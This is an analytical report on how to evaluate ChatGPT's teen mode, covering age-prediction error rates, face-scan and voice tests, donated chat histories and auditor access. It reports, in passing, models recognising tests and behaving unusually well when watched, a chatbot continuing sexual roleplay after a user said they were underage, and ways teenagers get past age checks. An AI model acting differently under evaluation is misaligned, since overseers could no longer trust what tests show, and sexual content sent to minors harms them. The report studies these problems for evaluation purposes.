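OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting an age that a user types, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. Caution about typed ages is reasonable because a novelist, a teacher preparing a lesson or a parent asking on a child's behalf might write "I'm 13", and a system that reacted to a single sentence would put many adults in teen mode. This defence is weaker here because the testers gave their age repeatedly and spent a week discussing topics that matched it. However,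 they also used the accounts during school hours, which may have made them look older.

The two-week figure explains the result only under certain conditions. Suppose the test used five accounts and OpenAI's system eventually catches every such user, with its decisions spread evenly over 14 days. Each account would then have a 50% chance of moving by day seven, and the chance that none of the five would move is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If the system eventually catches 60% of such users, with the same timing, that chance is about 17%. If it makes nearly all its decisions in the second week, a seven-day test would almost always find nothing. The result therefore points to late decisions, a modest detection rate, or both.

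Fowler makes a different objection, that seven days is a long time for a child to spend in the adult version. A two-week wait makes that objection stronger.

The Institute also reports that its testers saw no extra safeguards on these accounts, although OpenAI says it gives users interim protections while they wait. But the testers were looking for a change during the week, and they would not have seen one if those protections begin at sign-up.

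An evaluator could test for the interim protections by sending the same borderline requests from a new account with a stated age of 19 and from an account whose adult owner has verified their age. OpenAI stops running age prediction on verified accounts, so they presumably lack these protections. If the new account gets more cautious replies, the protections are probably real. Parents won't find the protections or the two-week wait mentioned in OpenAI's help page on age prediction.

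The Institute could also go back to its September accounts. If testers have kept using them in the same way, the Age entry in the settings would show whether the system has reclassified any of them since. Even one reclassified account would show that the system can detect a user like this, but takes more than a week to do so.

### Other tests with teenagers' accounts

Meta has run much larger tests on its competitors. Hundreds of contractors posed as minors and sent prompts about suicide, sex and drugs to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, which draws on WIRED's reporting. They sent more than 45,000 prompts in one round in August 2025. The project was still active on 21 April 2026, and none of the three companies knew about it, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and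 probe rival AI chatbots*. Meta called the project routine safety work.

Meta's secrecy had a methodological advantage because the companies it tested had no warning. The Youth AI Safety Institute asks a company for information before it starts testing, so the company could in principle treat likely test accounts differently, although there is no evidence that OpenAI did. With hundreds of contractors, Meta could also have used far more accounts than the Institute, and it could compare three products.

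But Meta competes with all three companies and had an interest in finding failures. Its contractors registered their accounts with birth dates under 18, so they tested how the chatbots treat declared minors but not whether the chatbots would identify undeclared ones. The reported activity also took place about four months before ChatGPT for Teens launched.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI using teenagers' accounts. It reported that the chatbots often handled a single clear prompt about mental health well, but did much worse in long conversations, where they missed warning signs and lost track of earlier ones. Evaluators should therefore report results by position in the conversation, since a 74% referral rate could be an average of 90% in the first few replies and 50% an hour later.

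The two assessments also treat follow-up questions differently. In 2025 Common Sense Media criticised chatbots for ending their replies with questions that kept teenagers talking instead of directing them to human care. In 2026 the Institute criticised ChatGPT for dropping its questions, because many had been safety checks. Both criticisms can be right, since asking whether a girl feels faint is different from asking whether she wants to keep chatting. But the Institute counted replies that contained any question, so graders would need to label the two kinds separately to show how many safety checks ChatGPT had lost.

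## How accurately systems identify the users a policy covers

Test accounts show how ChatGPT classified a few invented people. To measure how often age prediction is right, an evaluator needs many real people of known age and has to count both the teenagers the system treats as adults and the adults it treats as teenagers.

### Finding teenagers among a million accounts

Software that predicts age typically gives each account a score and flags the account as a teenager's if the score passes a cutoff, called the *threshold*. Three measures describe the results:

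- *Sensitivity* is the share of teenagers' accounts that the system flags.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of adults' accounts that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to teenagers.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts with an adult age on file, and 5% of them belong to teenagers. A system that flags teenagers with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% would find 40,000 of the 50,000 teenagers, but it would also restrict 47,500 of the 950,000 adults. Only 46% of the flagged accounts would belong to teenagers.

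The provider can move the threshold, but fewer mistakes of one kind then mean more of the other. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other rows show what the same system might do at other thresholds:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Teens missed | Adults restricted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% | 20,000 | 9,500 | 76% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 10,000 | 47,500 | 46% |
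| Low | 90% | 12% | 5,000 | 114,000 | 28% |

One argument for a low threshold is that a restricted adult can verify their age and leave teen mode, but a missed teenager stays unprotected. At the low threshold in the table, however, the provider would restrict 23 adults for every teenager it still missed.

Precision also depends on how many teenagers there are to find. If teenagers own a share π of the accounts, then:

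precision = (π × sensitivity) / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

If π were 15% instead of 5%, precision at the middle threshold would rise from 46% to 74% without any change to the software. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate carry over better from one population to another, as long as people in each category behave similarly in both.

The overall error rate is the least useful figure. At the middle threshold, the system makes 57,500 mistakes, an error rate of 5.75%. Software that classified every user as an adult would have a lower error rate, 5%, even though it would protect no minors.

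### What is public about ChatGPT's error rate

When OpenAI launched teen mode, it had not said how accurate its age prediction was in testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026). The available accuracy figures come from press reports in March 2026, when OpenAI planned and then shelved an "adult mode" for erotic chats.

The most specific figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that OpenAI's system at one point misidentified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's summary, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. That would be a sensitivity to minors of 88%. The summary gives no false-positive rate, so the system could have reached 88% by restricting many adults.

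It is also unclear whether the 12% is a share of all minors who use ChatGPT or only of those who register as adults. Engadget and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* both apply it to the roughly 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week, and conclude that the errors could expose millions of them. But a teenager who gives her real age goes into teen mode without any prediction. Suppose 70 million of the 100 million do this and the other 30 million register as adults. If the system misses 12% of those 30 million, it misses 3.6 million teenagers. If it misses 12% of all 100 million, the 12 million it misses must all be among the 30 million, so it identifies only 60% of the teenagers who register as adults.

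Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says the Financial Times reported an error rate of over 10% for the techniques OpenAI had introduced since the start of the year. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) also puts the rate above 10%, without specifying the kind of error. In a March article, The Next Web (2026) attributes a figure of about 10% to internal testing and interprets it as meaning that OpenAI could misclassify one user in ten. If so, most of the mistakes could easily be adults placed in teen mode. In the million-account example, a 10% error rate would mean 100,000 mistakes, of which at most 50,000 could be missed teenagers. But the figure might also be the Journal's 12%, stated less precisely.

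OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. Regulators have not set a standard to check the algorithm against. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) note that none of the American, British and European rules they discuss on protecting children online specifies an acceptable error rate.

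These figures all date from about the first ten weeks of the rollout, and OpenAI has said it keeps refining the model. They also fit poorly with the Youth AI Safety Institute's later test, in which none of the accounts registered as adult moved into teen mode within a week. If the 12% was still accurate in September, it probably applied to accounts with longer histories or included teenagers who had given their real age.

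### Face scans and people of known age

Independent measurements are much better for face scans, which are one way for users to leave ChatGPT's teen mode. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, ran six companies' algorithms on about 11 million photographs. The photographs came from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices, and the subjects' ages were on record.

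One of the tests copies a policy that shops use for alcohol. Under "Challenge 25", the algorithm passes anyone it estimates to be at least 25 and sends everyone else for another check, so that a 17-year-old has to look eight years older to get through. The table shows results for the immigration-office photographs. The rates for minors are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth, and the rates for adults cover ages 18 to 71:

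| Algorithm | 14-year-olds passed at 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 28 | Adults checked again at 25 | Adults checked again at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 0.8% | 4.7% | 1.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| ROC | 2.0% | 10.3% | 2.3% | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Yoti | 1.8% | 11.0% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| Dermalog | 3.9% | 13.4% | 4.1% | 12.2% | 19.3% |
| Unissey | 4.7% | 19.1% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 15.5% |
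| Neurotechnology | 20.0% | 35.3% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 20.9% |

NIST tests whether someone is an adult, so it uses "false positive" to mean a minor who passes. For a teen policy, the same mistake means the system missed a teenager.

Every algorithm passed 17-year-olds more often than 14-year-olds, so a test with many 14-year-olds would make any algorithm look better. Raising the cutoff from 25 to 28 cut the errors on 17-year-olds by about two-thirds or more, but it increased the number of adults sent for another check by at least half.

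These averages combine groups with very different results. At a cutoff of 25, Neurotechnology's algorithm passed 6% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. Yoti's passed 0.3% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe and 19% of women the same age born there. Most of the algorithms passed underage women more often than underage men, though Neurotechnology's did the opposite. Hanaoka and colleagues had no record of ethnicity, so they used region of birth as a rough substitute.

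Newer age-estimation algorithms are more accurate. NIST had tested 22 algorithms from 16 developers by April 2025, and Hanaoka (2025) reports in *FATE* average errors ranging from 1.8 years for Eastern European men to 3.3 years for East African women. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a May 2026 update showed smaller gaps between groups, and the lowest error rate in the Challenge 25 test was 1.7%.

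NIST's 2024 tests didn't include disguises or people who try again after failing. NIST also ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took over more than two decades. Between photographs taken on consecutive days, the estimates of his age changed by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years, depending on the algorithm. A teenager who narrowly fails a face scan might therefore pass by trying again with another photograph.

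A wrong result from the face scan can also undo a correct age prediction. Suppose 20% of the 40,000 teenagers found in the earlier example try to get back into the adult version with a selfie, and 10% of those succeed. Age prediction wouldn't catch those 800 teenagers again, because OpenAI stops predicting the age of verified users. How often this happens is unknown, and Persona, the company that checks ages for OpenAI, was not among the 16 developers NIST had tested by April 2025.

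### Three hidden failures in a speech test

Stewart and colleagues tested whether AI models can recognise a child by voice. They used recordings of 28 American children aged 5 to 10 and 250 aged about 8 to 11. They asked each model three times whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was.

The models judged a child to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their answers, depending on the model and the recordings. Only three of the 12 combinations of model and test condition met the 5% limit the researchers had set. Because every speaker was under 13, a model that called everyone a child would have scored perfectly, so the study can't show how often these models would misjudge an adult.

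Repeated attempts also increased the chance of at least one error here. In tests with various kinds of background noise, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly judged a child to be over 13 in only 6.1% of its answers. But the researchers asked it about each child 27 times, and it made this mistake at least once for 68% of the children.

The more worrying results concern failures that produced no error message:

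- **Corrupted recordings.** A software library encoded the audio twice, so Gemini received an unreadable string. It still gave confident answers for most clips and described young children as having resonant adult voices. Its average estimate was 36.8 years, when the children's average age was 7.4. The researchers spent months on other explanations, such as background noise, before they found the fault.
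- **A replaced model.** OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview during the study. On one set of recordings, its successor refused both yes-or-no questions in all 924 attempts at each. A company that had tested its age check on the old model would have had no evidence about the new one.
- **Contradictory answers.** In 3.2% of 8,340 pairs of answers, a model put the same speaker over 18 but not over 13. In one test, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni put speakers over 13 in 39.5% of its yes-or-no answers, but in only 8.9% of its numerical estimates.

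Testing a model separately from the product would miss the first two failures, so Stewart and colleagues recommend testing the whole path from the user's input to the final decision, and recording the software versions and dates.

They also show how much an error rate can depend on how researchers count refusals. On six-second recordings of the older children, GPT-4o answered the question about age 13 only about a third of the time, and 42.5% of those answers were wrong. The error rate across all these recordings would be 14.7% if a product treated every refusal as a sign of a child, and 80.1% if it treated every refusal as a sign of an adult. A provider that reports the accuracy of age prediction should likewise state how many accounts had too little history for a prediction and how it counted them.

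### Detecting a minor from a conversation

Text can contain fewer clues to a user's age than voice. In a study by Stewart and colleagues, Gemini classified 11.6% of 8- to 11-year-olds as over 13 from 30-second recordings, and GPT-4o classified 2.5%. When given transcripts instead, each model classified more than half of the children as over 13.

Longer conversations give a model more evidence of a user's age. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches a whole dialogue for signs of age, such as mentions of exams, parental rules, rent or shift work. A clue counts only if it concerns the speaker's own present situation, since a mother may write about her son's homework and an adult may remember school. The system must also quote the words that support its conclusion.

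On 1,665 Chinese dialogues in which nobody stated their age or school stage, the system had 90% sensitivity and 94% precision. The same language model with a simpler prompt had 88% sensitivity and 83% precision, so most of the improvement came from wrongly flagging fewer adults.

That precision would not carry over to a real platform, because half of the test dialogues came from minors. The published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 6%. If only 5% of users were minors, precision would fall to about 43%, close to the figure in the million-account example. Precision might be higher in practice, because Zhang and colleagues chose adults who were easy to mistake for teenagers, such as university students. It could also be lower, because language models wrote the dialogues from prepared material and real teenagers may reveal much less about themselves.

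The system also has to decide when to look for a user's age. In a separate test, the best version looked in 86% of the cases where it should have. If both rates held in real use and were independent, the system would identify about 78% of minors. When it finds too little evidence either way, it answers as it would for an adult, although Zhang and colleagues stress that this doesn't verify that the user is an adult.

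Even a perfect detector of this kind would serve a different purpose from ChatGPT's sorting step. A chatbot that notices a user's age in a conversation can adjust its next reply, and a mistake may lead to just one overcautious answer. The sorting step recategorises the account, which changes its settings, advertisements and safeguards in later chats, and an adult has to verify their age to reverse the change.

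Moving an account into teen mode therefore requires stronger evidence than adjusting a single reply. If a detector wrongly flags 6% of an adult's conversations, independently of each other, the chance of at least one wrong flag in 20 conversations is about 70%. A system that acted on a single flag would therefore move most adults into teen mode. Requiring five flags in 20 conversations would move fewer than 1% of them, but it would also leave a 13-year-old in the adult category if she mentioned her age once and otherwise asked about films.

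### Why months of behaviour are harder to test than a face

NIST can test a new face-scanning algorithm on photographs it already has. It withholds the photographs from developers, so they can't tune their software to them, and it tests every developer's algorithm on the same people. A similar test of ChatGPT's age prediction would need records of months of each person's private use. OpenAI holds those records, so running the age model on them would require its cooperation.

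Users' true ages are also hard to get. NIST's photographs came with ages from government records, but the teenagers who matter most for age prediction have given OpenAI a false age. People can't reliably work out their ages by reading their chats. When Zhang and colleagues asked 50 adults to judge 40 dialogues, most of which were chosen to be difficult, the adults were right only 73% of the time.

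A provider could test its age model on teenagers who gave their real age, but it would have to hide the stated age from the model, which normally uses it as a signal. Even then, teenagers who lie about their age may use ChatGPT differently from those who don't. Users who verify their age are also a skewed sample, because adults wrongly placed in teen mode have the strongest reason to do it. The number of adults who leave teen mode by verifying their age is only a minimum for the number of false positives, since other adults may put up with teen mode or stop using ChatGPT.

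OpenAI could still use verified users' earlier activity to test its age model. If a user proves today that she is 18 and has had her account for two years, the early part of her history belongs to a 16-year-old. With enough such users, OpenAI could run the model on those early months and count how many it would have flagged. This would be a sensible internal test, but it would not measure accuracy for 13-year-olds unless the accounts were much older, and it would raise privacy questions.

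Outsiders would have to recruit people and confirm their ages. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, they would need about 250 teenagers who had registered as adults. If such teenagers own 5% of adult-registered accounts, finding 250 would take a random sample of about 5,000 accounts. Recruiting through schools would be cheaper, but some teenagers would not admit to giving a false birth date.

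Sensitivity and false-positive rates both need a stated period, because an account can change category over time while a photograph stays the same. Sensitivity could be reported, for example, as the share of teenagers whom the system finds within 14 or 90 days of signing up. If the system wrongly moved 1% of the remaining adults into teen mode each month, a check in any one month would find few new mistakes, but about 11% of adults would be affected over a year.

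## Evidence from real users' conversations

People who let researchers check a chatbot's guess about their age could also share what they typed and how it answered. Test accounts lack the months of ordinary use in these records, with real moods, gaps between chats, and facts the system has saved along the way. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examines the memories ChatGPT had built up about people who donated their histories.

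In exchange, the evaluator can't control who asks what, as they could in a paired test. Real 15-year-olds and 30-year-olds ask different questions, so a difference in the replies may come from the age category, the question, or something the user wrote weeks earlier.

### How companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used about 47,000 conversation turns to audit three chatbots that people talked to as companions. For each chatbot, they estimated a *response policy*, meaning the probability of each kind of reply given what the user has just said. This policy describes the chatbot's behaviour and need not match any rule the company has published.

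They sorted user messages into five states: distress with an outside cause, distress from within, a request for help, a statement of belief, and everything else. They sorted replies into seven types, including advice, follow-up questions, emotional validation, and a single type for pushback, boundaries and referrals to outside help. Gemini 3 Flash did the labelling and agreed with the two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. But it identified only about a third of the replies in the pushback and referral type, which matter a lot in a safety audit.

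The next step was *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would best explain it. If Q(s, a) is the estimated long-run value of giving reply type a in state s, the policy is:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Where data is plentiful, this gives nearly the same answer as counting how often each reply follows each kind of message. It helps most with rare states. For statements of belief on Character.AI, simple counting assigned zero probability to 16 replies that appeared in held-out test conversations.

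The policy depends only on the user's latest message. A model that also used the chatbot's previous reply type predicted the next one 5 to 18 percentage points more accurately, so earlier turns matter. An evaluator interested in account history would have to add it to the model.

Chu and colleagues analyzed 531 transcripts, of which only 145 came from everyday use. Users of Character.AI, which hosts characters that people create, and Replika, which gives each user one companion, had donated 553, but the researchers removed very short ones and roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity. The other 386 transcripts came from an experiment in which 110 people talked once a week to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, with memory and a minimal system prompt. The results for GPT-4.1 therefore don't describe ChatGPT, and the differences between chatbots may partly reflect who took part and how.

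When users described distress from within, GPT-4.1 gave advice 30 percentage points more often than Replika and 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because the transcripts covered 112 characters.

Only the GPT-4.1 experiment could show change over time, which a test of the first week alone would miss. GPT-4.1's probability of asking a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week when users described distress from within, and by six or seven points when the distress had an outside cause. For distress from within, pushback, boundaries and referrals together rose by almost four points a week, with very little of the rise coming from pushback.

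Follow-up questions may have fallen because the users changed, not the chatbot. To check, Chu and colleagues recalculated each week's replies with the mix of user states held as it was in week one. Follow-up questions fell by 6.3 points overall with this adjustment and 6.2 without it, so a changing mix doesn't explain the fall. Users in the same state could still have disclosed more serious problems over time. In a simpler analysis of the raw frequencies, the decline was statistically significant for distress with an outside cause but not for distress from within.

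### What the age comparison can settle

Chu and colleagues also divided each chatbot's users into three age groups. The last column of the table is a rough 95% margin of error for a difference between the youngest and oldest groups. It counts each user as one observation and assumes that about half of each group gets the reply in question:

| Chatbot | Youngest | Middle | Oldest | Margin of error |
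|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58 (up to 27) | 49 (28–36) | 53 (over 36) | ±19 points |
| Character.AI | 17 (up to 25) | 11 (26–33) | 15 (over 33) | ±35 points |
| Replika | 9 (up to 32) | 9 (33–41) | 10 (over 41) | ±45 points |

Even these margins may be too narrow. The GPT-4.1 groups add up to 160, but only 110 people took part in that experiment. With 37 people in each group, the margin would be about 23 points.

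The age differences Chu and colleagues found don't look like the effect of an age rule. When users asked for help, GPT-4.1 gave advice 28 percentage points less often to the middle age group than to the youngest, and 30 points more often to the oldest than to the middle. When users stated beliefs, Replika responded with pushback, boundaries or referrals 65 points more often to the oldest group than to the youngest. Those two groups had only ten and nine people, and a few enormous transcripts supply most of Replika's turns, so one talkative user could have produced much of the gap. None of the age differences survived the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers describe them as exploratory.

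The youngest participant was 18, so even a much larger sample of the same kind would only allow comparisons among adults, all of whom a teen policy treats alike.

### What teenagers say happened to them

Public posts are one of the few places where teenagers describe these products without a researcher asking. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) searched 895,600 Reddit posts from 260 communities for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse, then used GPT-4o-mini to identify posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. They analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

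One user reported that a chatbot began flirting during a roleplay. The user told it they were underage, but it continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact with the user's character. Other users described chatbots that turned a parental character into a sexual one or continued after being told to stop.

If the first account is true, stating an age did not stop sexual content in that conversation. One such case would break a promise that stating an age always stops it, and the account gives testers an exact sequence to reproduce. It doesn't show whether the sorting step or the treatment step failed.

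Nobody verified the ages. On 1,000 labelled posts, the classifier was correct for 95% of the posts it attributed to teenagers, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts. It treated a stated age as strong evidence and mentions of school or parents as supporting evidence, so the posts it missed probably contained few such clues.

The posts also can't show how often the failure happens. About a fifth fell under a theme that included unwanted romantic and sexual behaviour. But the search terms skewed the sample towards troubled relationships with chatbots, and a teenager whose chatbot changed its behaviour when told her age has little reason to post about it. Fifty reports of ignored disclosures could come from 100 disclosures or from a million. Namvarpour and colleagues therefore don't generalise from these posts to teenagers in general.

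Users' testimony can reveal harms of over-protection that tests with synthetic personas would miss, because a persona can fail an age check but has no privacy or support to lose. One user left a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked for a face scan, because they feared hacking and exposure. Another said an app had helped them manage their mental health until it shut out minors.

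Using such posts raises a consent problem, since the posters may be children who never expected researchers to read what they wrote. Namvarpour and colleagues left out usernames and links and paraphrased the quotations, which protects the posters but makes the accounts harder for others to check.

### Donated histories

In *data donation*, people obtain their own records from a company and give them to researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users requested their ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donated it. The files included the conversations, the time of each message and the model that replied. Users elsewhere can get theirs through OpenAI's export feature. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated 202,590 conversations and reported their age, gender and country.

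These files contain much of what age prediction uses, including topics and times of use. If donors also reported the category in their Age setting, an evaluator would have an age, a category and real replies for the same person, and could estimate how often the sorting step is right and how protection differs between categories. But the setting shows only the current category, so replies from six months earlier may have been given under a different one.

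Cleaning the data can remove important accounts. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* excludes users who had sent ten or fewer messages, because there was too little to analyse. A study of age prediction should keep these users, since the system has the least evidence about them.

Selection is a bigger problem. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes recruitment from an already unusual group, adults who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had completed more than ten studies on Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Of 2,884 people in an earlier study, 767 donated their histories, and 425 (15% of the 2,884) donated again when the researchers returned.

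People with the most sensitive chats may be the least willing to donate them. Suppose 5% of teenagers have discussed self-harm with ChatGPT, and 10% of them donate their chat histories, compared with 30% of other teenagers. Only 1.7% of the donated histories would include the topic. The donations would badly understate how common such conversations are, but they could still show fairly well how ChatGPT responds, if its responses didn't affect who donated.

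Consent is harder still for minors. A researcher would normally need permission from both the teenager and a parent. But a 14-year-old who told ChatGPT she was 19 might have to admit this to her parents before she could take part, so the study would lose many of the teenagers it most needs. If no parent were involved, a child would have to decide alone whether to hand over years of private messages.

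One way around this is to recruit 18-year-olds and ask for their chats from when they were younger. They can consent for themselves, and the message dates show how old they were at the time. However, ChatGPT for Teens only launched in August 2026. An 18-year-old who donates chats in early 2027 can show how it treated a 17-year-old, but evidence about 13-year-olds would not be available until more than four years after the launch.

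Donors in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) learned from the consent form that researchers couldn't delete their histories later, because the researchers kept no link between a person and the data. That protects anonymity, but it is a lot to ask of a teenager who may regret the decision at 20. Researchers could instead give each donor a random code that identifies only the file, and delete the file on request.

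*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used a script that removed names and email addresses on the donor's computer before the upload. In a study of minors, the same precaution would leave researchers unable to contact a teenager whose latest messages described a suicide plan. Researchers have to decide how to handle such cases before they collect any data, and they should at least tell every donor where to get help.

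Researchers can use public collections of conversations without recruiting participants, but these collections lack the most important variable, the user's age. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that WildChat's users are anonymous, that their demographics are unknown, and that it is uncertain how many understood what they had agreed to. Researchers could search WildChat for users who state their age, but they would miss teenagers who don't.

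### When teenagers only seem better protected

Topic can affect replies more than any trait of the user. Chu and colleagues found that on Character.AI, the share of replies to ordinary messages that contained advice was 46 percentage points lower in personal conversations than in coding conversations. If teenagers and adults ask about different things, comparing their overall results can be badly misleading.

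Suppose donors supply 1,000 risky requests from teenagers and 1,000 from adults, with these results:

| Topic | Teenagers' requests | Protected | Adults' requests | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 800 | 720 (90%) | 300 | 270 (90%) |
| Dieting | 200 | 100 (50%) | 700 | 350 (50%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 (82%) | 1,000 | 620 (62%) |

Within each topic, this chatbot treats the two groups exactly the same. Teenagers seem 20 points better protected overall because they ask more about drugs, which the chatbot handles carefully for everyone. If the two groups' topics were swapped, teenagers would seem 20 points worse protected, though the chatbot would still treat both groups the same.

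*Standardisation* corrects for this by giving both groups the same mix of topics. To find out what the teen category does for teenagers, the evaluator should use the teenagers' mix:

adjusted rate = Σ (topic's share of teenagers' requests) × P(protected | topic, group)

For adults, this is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, and the gap disappears.

*Weighting* reaches the same answer by counting some adult requests more than others. With equal numbers of teenagers' and adults' requests, the weight is:

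w = P(teenager | request) / P(adult | request)

Each drugs request from an adult gets a weight of 800/300, or 2.67, and each dieting request gets a weight of 200/700, or 0.29. A statistical model can estimate these weights from many features at once, such as topic, wording and severity. Weighting reduces precision because a minority of the requests now carry most of the weight. The usual formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 457 for the 1,000 adult requests.

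An evaluator can also use *matching*, which pairs each teenager's request with a similar one from an adult and discards requests that have no match. The number discarded is worth reporting because adults rarely make some of the requests teenagers do, such as asking how to hide a vape from their parents, and no adjustment can make up for the missing adult requests.

These methods remove only the differences the evaluator has measured. Conversations about "dieting" could include a teenager who wants to fast for five days and an adult who wants a soup recipe. It is also a mistake to adjust for anything the chatbot's treatment may have changed, such as conversation length. If teen mode leads ChatGPT to refuse more requests and refused users give up, the teenagers with long conversations will mostly be those it didn't refuse.

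### Replaying real requests with a different user

A hybrid design keeps the real requests but lets the experimenter control what varies. In 2024 OpenAI used it to study *first-person fairness*, or fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Researchers generated new replies to real ChatGPT requests, changing only the user's name to suggest a different gender, race or ethnicity. A language model then compared the replies, so that people didn't need to read private chats.

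The study covered two genders, four racial and ethnic groups, 66 tasks and six models. Where a name changed the reply, fewer than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. That result is for models from 2024 or earlier, tested mainly in English and with common American names. Many users never tell ChatGPT their name, and other details about them may affect its replies too. OpenAI still lists a first-person fairness evaluation in the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6.

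*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a later study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, changes the model instead of the user. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut conversations off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They wanted to predict how often each kind would occur after the new model's release.

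OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. For that model, the method beat a simple no-change assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, though it did better where rates had changed substantially.

Real requests also make a test much harder to recognise. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the genuine ones as tests, but it correctly classified nearly all of the conventional tests. A chatbot is therefore less likely to notice that a replay is a test and behave unusually well as a result.

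OpenAI could combine the two designs by replaying teenagers' requests twice, once with the account in the teen category and once in the adult one. Both runs would use the same requests, so topic could not explain a difference between the responses. Many flaws in the simulation would affect both runs and largely cancel out. The comparison should start with messages that open a conversation, since later messages respond to replies that ChatGPT wrote under the original category. This comparison would test only the treatment step, because OpenAI would set the category itself.

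The sample would still omit some conversations. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded Temporary Chats, which a teenager might well choose for an embarrassing question. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If teenagers sent a tenth of the messages, a failure that affected only them would have to occur once in every 20,000 of their messages to reach that overall rate. OpenAI could detect rarer failures by sampling more conversations from teenagers.

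Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The misbehaviour rates in these replies were usually within a factor of about three of those in ChatGPT, even though the conversations were two to three years old. Predictions were far worse for behaviour involving tools and long tasks.

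An outside evaluator could take a few hundred risky opening messages from WildChat and send each one to ChatGPT from a teen account and an adult account. This would be a controlled comparison using real requests. But the ages of the people who wrote them are unknown, so the result would show how ChatGPT treats teen and adult accounts on those requests, which may differ from the ones teenagers send.

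## What access auditors have and what they need

OpenAI could replay the requests teenagers actually send, because it holds the conversations and controls each account's category. An outside auditor can't do this without OpenAI's help. The help an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is testing, and more access can expose private chats, reveal how to get around the age check, or give the company influence over what the auditor publishes.

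### Seven forms of access

The table runs from the least access to the most:

| Access | Unknown it can settle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Whether a user can get around a safeguard | Months of work to build an account history |
| Test accounts from the provider, with a chosen category and history | Whether history changes how the product treats a user | The provider knows which accounts belong to the auditor |
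| A readout of the category and its timing | When the system decides, and whether it has decided yet | Details that could help teenagers avoid detection |
| A sandbox (a separate test copy) with adjustable user attributes | Which attribute changes the result | The copy may differ from the live product |
| Replay of consented histories | How often the sorting step finds real teenagers | Use of volunteers' private records |
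| Queries on logs | How often something happens to real users | The provider runs the queries, and errors are hard to spot |
| Staff-like access | Whether reviewers and internal procedures work | Redactions and dependence on the provider |

Auditors can test a product as ordinary users without exposing anyone's data or losing their independence. The Youth AI Safety Institute needed only this access to discover that changing a device's time zone defeats Quiet Hours.

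A provider such as OpenAI can save the auditor months by writing a creation date, a year of homework chats and a linked parent into a test account's records. If OpenAI also sets the category to "teen" by hand, the auditor can test only the treatment step. If OpenAI instead lets its age model run as usual on the inserted history, the auditor can test the sorting step too. The auditor should ask for more accounts than the test needs and pick some at random, which makes it harder for OpenAI to prepare particular accounts.

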